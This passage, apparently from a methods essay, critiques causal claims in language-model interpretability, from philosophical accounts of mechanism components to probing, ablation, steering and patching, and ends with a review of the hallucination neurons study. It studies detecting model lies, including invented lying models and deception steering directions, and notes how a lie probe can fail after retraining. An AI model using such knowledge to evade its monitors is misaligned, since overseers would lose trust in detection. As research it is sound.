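A part can lie between input and output and still fail the experiments. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same unless the body is under strain. The inhibition experiment therefore fails for each kidney, even though both were regulating the concentration. If this failure proved that a part was irrelevant, we would have to conclude that neither kidney regulates the blood.

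Craver and colleagues' other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, so it passes the inhibition test. But nobody can move the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, which only stays in place. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, and say that every mechanism they know of relies on such stable structures. In the worm, the nerve signal depends on the structure of a chemical messenger but does not alter it.

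For these reasons Craver and colleagues describe their criterion as sufficient but not necessary. Researchers can also use correlations, timing or anatomy to find components. For instance, two unconnected neurons cannot pass a signal directly to each other.

The bracket is a weak point in their account, though. As Baumgartner and Casini observe, pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket cannot lie *causally* between pedalling and moving. It is only present at the time. If standing conditions count as components, then so do gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road. Counting only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but it would also bring back the idea of a whole that has parts, which Craver and colleagues removed from their new account when they defined the phenomenon by its input and output.

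### Passing every test without passing anything on

Baumgartner and Casini raise a more serious objection about parts that do change with the input. They distinguish three possible meanings of "causally between". It might cover standing conditions that affect the process, such as the bracket, but then gravity counts as well. It might mean that one causal path runs from the input to the part and another from the part to the output. In that case, the recording experiment and either of the other two would be enough, and the matching condition would be redundant. Or it might mean that influence actually travels from input to output through the part.

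A causal path can exist even if no influence travels all the way along it. In an example adapted from Baumgartner and Casini, a drug lowers the level of a hormone, and hair grows when that level falls below a certain threshold. If the drug cannot push the level that low, each link is real but the drug never makes hair grow. The matching condition would catch this case, because the hormone levels the drug produces don't overlap with those that affect hair. Baumgartner and Casini therefore constructed another example in which the levels do match.

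Their example is abstract, but it is easier to follow as an invented language model. The input is a famous name in the question, and the output is a false answer instead of a refusal. There are two neurons, P and Q, and three prompt formats, which play the part of background conditions. Q is active whenever the question contains a famous name. The rest depends on the format:

- In format 1, P is always active. The model answers falsely if P and Q are both active.
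- In format 2, P is never active unless someone stimulates it. The model answers falsely if P is active.
- In format 3, P is active whenever there is a famous name. The model answers falsely if Q is active.

Researchers who don't know these rules test neuron P, and happen to run each experiment in a different format.

| Experiment on P | Format | Famous name | Q | P | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
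| Inhibit | 1 | Yes | On | Forced off (otherwise on) | No (otherwise yes) |
| Stimulate | 2 | No | Off | Forced on (otherwise off) | Yes (otherwise no) |
| Record | 3 | Yes | On | On | Yes |

Every experiment succeeds. The matching condition also holds, because P is either on or off throughout. But a famous name never causes a false answer through P. In formats 1 and 2, P affects the answer but the name does not affect P, while in format 3 the name affects P but P does not affect the answer. If influence has to travel through a component, then P is not a component, and the four conditions are not sufficient.

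Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test from the literature on causation: hold the background fixed, block the other path, and check whether the input still makes a difference. Here this means choosing one format, holding Q at the value it has without a famous name, and then adding the name.

| Format | Q | P without the name → with it | False answer without the name → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
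| 1 | Held off | On → on | No → no |
| 2 | Held off | Off → off | No → no |
| 3 | Held off | Off → on | No → no |

The answer never changes, so no influence passes through P. Holding Q on and removing the name gives the same result. If the researchers instead hold P off and use format 3, adding the name turns Q on and produces a false answer, so the name affects the answer through Q.

To run the test, researchers must already know which other paths exist, block them without disturbing anything else, and keep the background stable. This is hard in a worm and easier in a language model, where researchers can repeat a run exactly and set any activation they like. They still have to know which paths to block.

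A simpler precaution, running every experiment in the same format, would also have exposed P, because P fails at least one experiment in each format. In format 1, stimulating P without a famous name produces no false answer. In format 2, the recording finds P inactive, and in format 3, inhibiting P leaves the false answer in place. The example works only because the format changes between experiments. For a part that is simply on or off, the original experiments are enough if researchers run them all against one background and check that the part is off without the input. Stimulating P while the name is absent leaves Q in its resting state, as the blocking test requires. The objection is correct against the criterion as Craver and colleagues wrote it, since they did not mention the background in any of the four conditions, but the criterion needs only a fairly small repair.

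Real neurons are active to different degrees, so the blocking test remains useful. It can also show how much of the input's influence passes through a part, whereas meeting the four conditions shows only that the part belongs to the mechanism.

### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini have another objection, which a fixed background does not answer. Craver originally aimed to identify "all and only" the components of a mechanism, but a merely sufficient criterion can never show that a part isn't a component. They prefer *No De-Coupling*, a theory they first published in 2017, which turns the earlier objection into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing its components, then that impossibility can be used to define a component.

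On this theory, a part is a component if, and only if, it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: the activities in the set take place within the phenomenon, in space and time.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon that researchers have included in their analysis also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- Minimality: no member is superfluous. If researchers removed any one of them, the coupling would fail.
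- No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon researchers add.

The last condition matters most, and Baumgartner and Gebharter had already given the reasoning behind it. Suppose a touch folds the Mimosa's leaves and also changes its cells. The touch could be causing two unrelated things. If so, researchers who keep trying other ways to fold the leaves should eventually find one that doesn't change the cells. If they never do, the best explanation is that the change in the cells is part of the folding.

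The disputed cases have definite answers under the theory. Both kidneys are components, though possibly as members of different sets, and the bottom bracket is not a component, because nothing that makes someone pedal also changes the bracket. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that the theory also describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does. Their main case is long-term potentiation, a much-studied model of how brain cells store information.

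However, nobody can finish the search. No matter how many causes researchers have tried, the next one might change the phenomenon without changing the set. Nor can they finish ruling out a part, because a part that fails in one set may belong to another. Krickel doubts that scientists really reason this way, and gives the example of someone who stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windshield. Krickel argues that a criterion that requires only that each intervention affect *some* member of a set cannot exclude the windshield. This criticism was aimed at Baumgartner and Gebharter's earlier version. The minimality condition seems to answer it, but only for someone who already has a nearly complete set, since a set that already contains the engine and wheels would not need the windshield.

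Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018) propose a quicker test in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*. They assume that every change in a whole comes with a simultaneous change in some component at each lower level. If an intervention changes the whole, and only one thing changes with it at a given lower level, that thing must be a component. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors whose gains add up to the gain of the whole. If a technician alters the gain of one transistor and nothing else at that level, and the overall gain changes at the same moment, that one experiment shows that the transistor is a component of the mechanism. The heat sink that cools the transistor, by contrast, is part of the amplifier but not of the mechanism for amplification. The test is hard to apply because the technician has to be sure that nothing else at the transistor's level changed.

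### Whether a component is more than an intermediate cause

On the 2021 account, a component is whatever lies causally between input and output. This resembles what statisticians already call a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. For example, blood pressure is a mediator when a drug prevents strokes by lowering it. If this account is right, it is fair to ask what the philosophy of mechanisms has added.

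Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, answers that it has added nothing distinctive. Matched interlevel experiments avoid the incoherence of the old criterion, but they do so by replacing wholes and parts with a sequence of causes in time. In classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, Şerban finds that those meeting the four conditions show causal mediation without needing any further relation between part and whole. Şerban thinks that research on mechanisms succeeds because its methods are good at tracing causes across several scales.

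Baumgartner and Casini agree that the 2021 account makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, and they see this as a reason to reject it. Craver and colleagues themselves write that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation", and they count the fit with statistical work in their favour. But they maintain that the relation between a part and the whole process is not causal. The neuron's firing causes the worm's later movement, but it doesn't cause the worm's reversal, meaning the whole process from the tap to the movement, because the firing is one step in that process.

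The causal reading is enough for most questions about false statements. An engineer who wants fewer false answers needs to know which activity to change and what will follow, and identifying a mediator provides that whether or not the mediator counts as a component. The disagreement matters more when someone claims that a circuit and a set of neurons are the same mechanism at two levels of description, because a chain of causes alone does not establish which items are parts of which.

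### Judging a component while the philosophers disagree

No one in this dispute thinks that recording a neuron's activity is enough to show that it belongs to a mechanism. A neuron may be active before false answers and quiet before true ones, but blood flow in the brain also correlates with behavior without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Every account above except No De-Coupling also requires changing the neuron and checking whether the answers change. No De-Coupling requires a long search for causes of false answers that don't affect the proposed components, and finding a correlation in one dataset doesn't meet that requirement.

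When a paper does report interventions, a reader should check whether the experiments share the same background conditions, which for a language model include the prompt wording, chat format, decoding settings and model version. Researchers can easily record neurons on trivia questions, silence them on questions with false premises, amplify them under a third set of instructions, and then present the results as one body of evidence. Even if each result is sound, the model may not produce any single false answer in the way the paper describes. The format-dependent steering direction of Aghzal and colleagues showed that this risk is practical.

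If silencing a neuron doesn't change the model's false answers, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may have compensated for its loss. Researchers can test this by silencing the neuron and its likely substitutes together. If the false answers stop, at least one neuron in the group was contributing, and silencing smaller combinations can show which. If the answers still don't change, that is stronger evidence that the neuron is irrelevant, but not proof.

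Parts that a model needs to produce any sentence at all will pass an inhibition experiment, because silencing them stops false answers along with true ones. Whether such parts count as components is disputed, so it is better to report them separately. To find out whether a part is involved in falsehood in particular, researchers can check whether its activity differs between questions the model answers falsely and similar questions it answers correctly. They can also check whether silencing the part produces a true answer or a refusal, rather than nonsense.

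Passing every test supports only the claim that a part is *a* component. A paper that claims to have found *the* mechanism implies that its list of components is complete, or at least that any missing components make little difference. Matched interlevel experiments cannot show this, because they test only the candidates researchers have tried, one at a time. Reversing the blocking test can help. Researchers hold every proposed component at the value it would have without the input, then supply the input and count how many false answers still appear. If half of them do, those answers can arise without any change in the proposed components, so either the mechanism is missing parts or another mechanism also produces false answers.

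## Testing a component inside a language model

Researchers have a tool for each of the four results that matched interlevel experiments require. They record a component's activity, often with a probe, inhibit the component by ablation and stimulate it by steering. Activation patching gives the component a value that it actually takes in another run, so it is the best check on whether the experiment and normal use involve the same activity. Each tool supports a fairly narrow conclusion, but people often draw a stronger one.

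| Test | Condition | Question it answers | Stronger claim it is mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Record | Does this activity contain information about whether the answer is false? | The model uses this information to produce the answer. |
| Ablation | Inhibit | Does the output change without the component's usual contribution? | If it changes, false answers require this component. If not, the component is irrelevant. |
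| Steering | Stimulate | Does pushing the activity change the output? | The model produces false answers by changing this activity itself. |
| Patching | Match | How much of the difference between two runs does the component carry? | This component is the mechanism. |

### Reading a component with a probe

To find out whether a layer contains information about whether the model will answer falsely, researchers run the model on many questions and store the layer's activations, *h*, at the end of each question. They label each run by whether the answer was false. Then they choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for false answers and negative for true ones, and test whether the sign of this sum predicts false answers to new questions.

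*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, discusses a similar case, a probe that predicts refusals. A probe may decode refusal from a layer that plays no part in producing it, because an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both that layer's activations and the refusal. For false answers, this could be how obscure the subject is. Different probes can also reach the same accuracy with weights that point in different directions, and the model uses at most some of these directions.

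Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing, which turns out to be too easy a standard.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

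*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and recommends repeating each analysis on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its simplest demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomized copy of BERT, an early Google language model. Several patterns of activity in the copy correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

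A network with random weights can pass a probing test because it still gives each word its own pattern of numbers. Random layers scramble the patterns without erasing them, so a probe can learn which ones go with "awful" or "dull".

The paper turns this into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to *B* randomized networks and count the number *k* on which it does at least as well as on the trained one. Then

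*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 randomized networks the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01. Three demonstrations used 100 randomized networks each:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. On no layer did they do significantly better than on the randomized copies.
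- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than the randomized copies at distinguishing nouns, verbs and so on.
- **Places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly ahead.

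The same problem could easily affect a probe for false answers. Suppose a model gets most questions about minor footballers wrong and most questions about capital cities right. A probe can then predict errors from the wording of the question, and would do so just as well on a network with random weights, provided the labels still came from the trained model's answers. Comparing the probe's accuracy on the two networks separates what the trained model has computed from what can be predicted from the question alone.

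The paper calls this a low bar. A probe that clears it detects something that training put in the model, but the model may not use it.

### Silencing a component

Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). If some false answers disappear, the component contributed to them on those prompts. Other components might still be able to produce the same answers.

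If ablating a component doesn't change the model's output, later parts of the model may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads. Their measure uses the *logit*, the score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token, excluding any effect through later components.

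Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Without compensation, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the difference:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families, using ordinary text rather than one specialized task. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

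Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head tends to make the activations smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the rescaling is 2%, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also found that replacing a head's output with zeros can badly distort the scale and can raise the logit of a token that the head was supporting. Resample ablation is safer in this respect because it substitutes an output that the head actually produces.

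When other components compensate for a removed one, its direct effect differs from the total effect of removing it. Stimulating a component can also reveal compensation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Silencing either one alone changes nothing because the other still copies the input, so a researcher who relied on single ablations would wrongly discard both. But forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on.

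Ablation can also impair unrelated abilities, so researchers should check whether the model can still do unrelated tasks, as well as record what replaced the false answers. Mueller and colleagues call the relevant standard *selectivity*, meaning that an explanation should cover the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. They observe that researchers seldom measure selectivity, because they assume that an explanation that is small and faithful to the model will also be selective.

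### Pushing a component

Steering replaces the activations *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* is the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the average activations on untruthful runs from the average on truthful ones. If the model's honesty then rises and falls with *α*, they have found a way to control its honesty. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model has an internal honesty variable.

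An invented model shows why. It has two components, C and D, from which it computes an honesty score:

score = D − 0.5 + max(0, C − 3)

The model tells the truth when the score is positive. D is normally 1 but drops to 0 when the instructions give the model a reason to mislead. In normal use, C happens to be 0.9 when there is such a reason and 1.1 otherwise.

| Run | C | D | max(0, C − 3) | Score | Answer |
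|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to mislead | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | True |
| Reason to mislead | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Same, C ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Same, C patched from the truthful run | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Same, C steered by +3 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | True |

A probe on C detects every lie, and steering C turns a lie into the truth. But without steering, C has no effect on the model's answers, because its term in the score is always zero. The steering moved C by 3, which is 15 times the natural difference of 0.2 between truthful and untruthful runs. Ablating C on a truthful run also changes nothing, because D alone keeps the score at 0.5.

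Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a route like this a *hidden pathway* in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They built a small network in which a modest intervention activates one. They took the average difference in activations between two classes of input and added it, unamplified, to the activations of the second class. In one of two cases, the network switched to the first class only because a unit that was silent in every natural run became active. When they moved the edited activations back into the first class's natural range, the network no longer switched. Keeping an intervention small therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

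Steering vectors that change a real language model's output can be much larger than the natural changes in its activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to turn the present tense into the past, and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They compared the steering vectors with the natural change in activations between prompts whose examples were scrambled and prompts whose examples showed the task correctly. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of natural size had little effect. The successful steering therefore did not reproduce what the model normally does at that layer. The directions may still play a part in normal processing, since a model may spread a task over many layers, so that a natural change at one of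 them is not enough.

The strength of an intervention can affect the kind of output as well as its amount. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), researchers amplified a feature for tennis in a model that normally named baseball as its favourite sport. The model named soccer at strength 1 and talked about tennis only at strength 2.

#### Comparing with random directions

If adding a vector in any direction changes the output, then a change in output is not evidence that the chosen direction has a special role. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of directions that make a model use analogies, reports that random vectors of the same length left its main score unchanged at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector reduced the use of analogies, as expected.

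Steering with a random direction can also change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares deception directions with six random ones, on prompts where a model deceives without being told to. Without steering, a judge gave the model a fabrication score of 6.2. At the greatest strength, random directions produced scores from 3.1 to 11.8. One deception direction reduced the score to 3.7, which is within that range, so this result doesn't show that the direction has a specific effect on deception. Steering at a third of that strength gave better evidence, because the same direction reduced the score to 1.0 while the random directions produced scores between 4.5 and 7.0.

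Six random directions are rather few. If a chosen direction beats all six, the formula for randomized networks gives *p* = 1/7, or about 0.14. Beating twenty would bring *p* below 0.05.

The deception study also scored coherence, which helps detect general damage to the model. Subtracting another of its deception directions at full strength raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 35.8 and lowered coherence from 100 to 80. The higher fabrication score could reflect more deception, or the model could be saying more false things because it was disrupted.

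An intervention can also do subtler damage by biasing the model towards certain answers whatever the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected concepts into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed them. The injections might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question, so the researchers repeated them with unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The number of yes answers did not increase. The same check is needed when intervening on a direction seems to make a model confess to lying.

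### Patching activity from another run

Patching measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Researchers choose a quantity *m*, such as the logit of the false answer minus the logit of the true one. Mueller and colleagues define the *indirect effect* of a component as

indirect effect = *m*(normal run) − *m*(same run with the component set to *v′*),

where *v′* is usually the component's value in another run. Suppose that *m* is 2.0 when the model answers falsely and −1.0 on a similar question that it answers truthfully. If patching the component from the truthful run reduces *m* from 2.0 to 0.5, its indirect effect is 1.5, or half of the total difference of 3.0. The model still gives the false answer, but by a smaller margin.

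Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the false run into the truthful one. The first patch tests whether the component's activity is enough to restore the truthful answer, and the second tests whether the truthful answer depends on that activity. A component with a backup can pass the first test and fail the second. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both, but note that another component might still have the same effects, so the two patches together don't show that this is *the* mechanism.

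Although *v′* is a natural value, its combination with the surrounding activations may not be. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (*r*, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, *r*), gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods moved activations outside their natural distribution in practice. This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the change.

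The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation that is more than two standardized units from its component's average, and treats the patch as suspect if it also has a sizeable effect on the output. This threshold makes sense for a single number but seems too strict for a long list of numbers, because a normal activation with 100 independent entries is typically about 10 units from the average.

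Shih and colleagues describe a patch that passes a more demanding test. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a yes-or-no value that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this value but left the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they also changed the next move, the next state changed as the rules required. The edit therefore changed something the model calculates with, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer.

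Ordinary steering produced similar behaviour through a very different internal change. In one version of the task, it produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of the steering vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the directions that carried the edited value.

Researchers could test an explanation of lies in the same way. If they have changed a model's representation of whether a car was in an accident, its answers about repairs and insurance should change to match. If only its statement about the accident changes, they have probably altered the output without changing the representation.

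#### Effects that depend on the prompt

An intervention can work on every tested prompt and fail on others. Aghzal and colleagues' steering direction, for example, failed when the list of actions changed format. Grant and colleagues show that a side effect may appear only in some contexts. In an extension of their small network, one edit produced the intended class while a number representing the context was below 0.75. Above 0.75, it produced a third class, which the context alone would not have produced until the number reached 1. Experiments run only below 0.75 would have missed this side effect. Researchers can't test every context, but they can search for a component using some formats and topics and test it on others.

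### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Any causal conclusion from these tests depends on *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a result singles out the claimed cause. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls on researchers to disclose these assumptions and lists three for patching: the chosen components must include every causal pathway, the patch must not activate dormant pathways, and the measured quantity must capture the behaviour in question. The invented honesty model shows what happens when steering violates the second assumption by activating a dormant pathway.

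Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all. A second audit, of 30 papers by two coders, also found no such section, but it is weaker evidence because the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. More importantly, five of the first ten papers relied on a good score on some measure instead of arguing that the component was the cause, and three more partly did so. Because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, these numbers show that disclosure is not standard practice, but they can't be used to estimate how common the omission is.

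Joshi and colleagues list seven gaps between what papers imply and what their evidence supports. Four have already come up: treating correlation as causation, decodability as use, sufficiency as necessity, and results on some prompts as general results. The other three concern uniqueness. Finding a circuit that produces a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only one. Finding the single direction that best predicts a concept doesn't show that the model uses only one, since the concept may occupy several. A method that fits the activations well may have found only one of many equally good descriptions.

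A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Between 47% and 54% used wording that could suggest more than the method supports, depending on how conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were counted. Language models coded the claims and agreed only moderately about their strength. When the main model repeated the work under a fixed procedure, its figure dropped to 42%. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", so the study measures how easily readers could misunderstand the papers, not how often the papers are wrong.

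### When prediction and control are enough

Some researchers reply that these concerns matter little if an explanation works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, who propose judging methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by internal scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, treating explanations as models that help people predict and control a system. But it adds that a test of usefulness can still produce a spurious finding if it lacks a control condition or an estimate of uncertainty.

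The reply holds when the purpose is control, the conditions of use match those of testing, and someone will notice failures. An engineer who wants a web agent to stop clicking on search boxes that aren't there can measure errors before and after steering, and again whenever the prompt changes. Mueller and colleagues say that people who edit models should mainly aim for performance on the task, and don't necessarily need a hypothesis about how the component works. They still want the edit to be small and to work on new data.

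Predicting and preventing a model's false statements isn't enough when someone wants to know why the model makes them, or needs the explanation to remain true after the model changes. In the invented honesty model, C predicts every lie and can prevent them, so it passes both pragmatic tests. If developers retrain the model and C then settles at 1.1 on every run, the probe on C will detect no lies. But D will still drop to 0 whenever there is a reason to mislead, and the model will lie as often as before.

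Joshi and colleagues also raise this as their main objection. Success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly treats practical usefulness as one of several virtues of a good explanation. It distinguishes fitting the data researchers had when they formed the explanation from predicting data they had not yet seen. For a lie detector that will monitor future models, only predicting unseen data is of much use.

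### A checklist of controls

1. **Assumptions.** State what must be true for the experiment to support the causal claim, and test at least one of those assumptions.
2. **Randomized networks.** Repeat the analysis on at least 20 networks with random weights, and report the difference from the trained model.
3. **Natural range.** Report how much the component varies in normal use and how far the intervention moved it. Repeat the intervention at natural size.
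4. **Random directions.** Steer with at least 20 random directions of the same length and report the full range of effects. Steer the chosen direction both ways.
5. **Compensation.** Compare the component's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it, and ablate likely backups together. Use resample ablation as well as zeros.
6. **General damage.** Count how many false answers became true answers, refusals or nonsense. Measure coherence, unrelated tasks and questions the model used to answer correctly.
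7. **Patching both ways.** Patch from truthful runs into false ones and from false runs into truthful ones, and report the share of the difference that the component carries.
8. **Consequences.** Check whether later answers that depend on the edited information change to match.
9. **New prompts.** Test on wordings, formats and topics that played no part in finding the component.

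## The hallucination neurons study, judged step by step

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues gave the name H-neurons to the few neurons that predict a model's false answers. They argued that these neurons drive a general tendency to comply with the user, and traced them to pre-training. Other groups have since confirmed that such neurons predict false answers, but the evidence that the neurons cause those answers is much weaker.

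### How Gao and colleagues chose the neurons

Gao and colleagues started with the 1,000 TriviaQA questions that the model always answered correctly and the 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. A second model, GPT-4o, marked the words in each answer that carried the factual claim, such as "Paris" but not "The answer is".

They then measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its layer. Write *h* for the layer's feed-forward output at one token, and *h*ⱼ for the output that neuron *j* would produce alone. The measure, known as CETT, is

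CETTⱼ = ‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where the bars stand for length. It captures size and ignores direction. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with outputs of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. The total would have length 5, so the neurons would score 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4, so CETT is not a share of the output. Nor does a high score mean that the neuron favours a false answer over a true one.

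For each answer, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's score over the marked words, and separately over the remaining words. If every answer contains both kinds of word, this gives 4,000 examples. They trained a classifier to pick out the 1,000 that came from the marked words of false answers. They included the unmarked words to screen out neurons that respond to ordinary phrasing. But a neuron that is active on the marked words of every answer, true or false, already separates the target examples from the two thirds of the others that came from unmarked words. The classifier may therefore give some weight to neurons related to answering in general.

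The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's score by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Training minimizes

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights),

and the second term drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the ones left with a positive weight.

The constant λ controls how many neurons are kept. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. This was a sensible way to avoid neurons that the model needs for other things, but it means that the selection of neurons is not independent of the effect of silencing them. Suppose one value of λ gives neurons that detect false answers with accuracy 0.82 and leave trivia performance at 0.50 when silenced, while another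 gives 0.80 and 0.60. The rule picks the second, because its sum is 1.40 rather than 1.32. If a later test finds that silencing the neurons does little harm to trivia performance, that is partly because they were selected that way. The bias is probably small, because only one number was tuned this way, and it matters less for tests on other material.

### How well the neurons detect false answers

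Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families on trivia (TriviaQA), general questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented entities. The H-neurons generally gave higher accuracy than randomly chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues put the gap in the original study at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

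The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier failed on invented entities. This failure matters because there is no fact to retrieve about a made-up medicine, so the model can go wrong only by answering. If H-neurons carry a tendency to answer whether or not the model knows the answer, they should work best on these questions.

Cavus and colleagues replicated the study on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They detected false answers in every combination of model and dataset, using between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons. The detection scores for Gemma were 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, where chance is 0.5. They describe their margins as larger than the original ones, but the two studies used different measures, so their results can be compared only in direction, not in size.

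Results differ on how well detection transfers to new domains. In the replication, a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on NQ-Open. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports much worse transfer between six domains in tests of five open models. Its classifiers averaged 0.783 in the domain where they were trained and 0.563 elsewhere.

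The choice of tasks probably explains most of this difference. Cavus and colleagues used three collections of short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included the sentiment of financial news, moral judgments and vulnerabilities in code, and mislabeling a news sentence is a very different error from inventing a capital city. When a task has only two or three possible answers, a classifier may learn which answer the model is giving instead of whether that answer is false. That could be why one classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, far below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such scores differently, as a sign that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. Under either interpretation, the H-neurons found with trivia questions seem to detect false answers to factual questions, which is still useful, but not errors in general.

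### Detection without localization

A few neurons can be enough to detect a model's false answers even if the model produces those answers elsewhere. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) also detects false answers from very few neurons, but it draws no conclusion about causes because it includes no interventions.

The penalty on absolute weights makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose two neurons always have identical activity and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2. It can use weights (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1), and the penalty is the same for all three. Accidental details of the data or the software then determine which neuron keeps a nonzero weight. A penalty on *squared* weights would be 4 for the first two options and 2 for the third, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

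Cavus and colleagues designed their five diagnostics to address this problem. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B, and the warning levels are rules of thumb.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the set has a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Overlap when the training data are resampled | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
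| Overlap with the top neurons under a squared penalty | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Silencing random neurons from the same layers | Similar effect | Trivia accuracy 0.482, against 0.472 for H-neurons |
| Overlap between datasets | At or near zero | 4, 1 and 0 shared neurons; none common to all three |

The overlap under resampling is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight neurons that share five score 5/11, or about 0.45. So someone who repeated the procedure on a slightly different sample of the same questions could easily get a different list of neurons.

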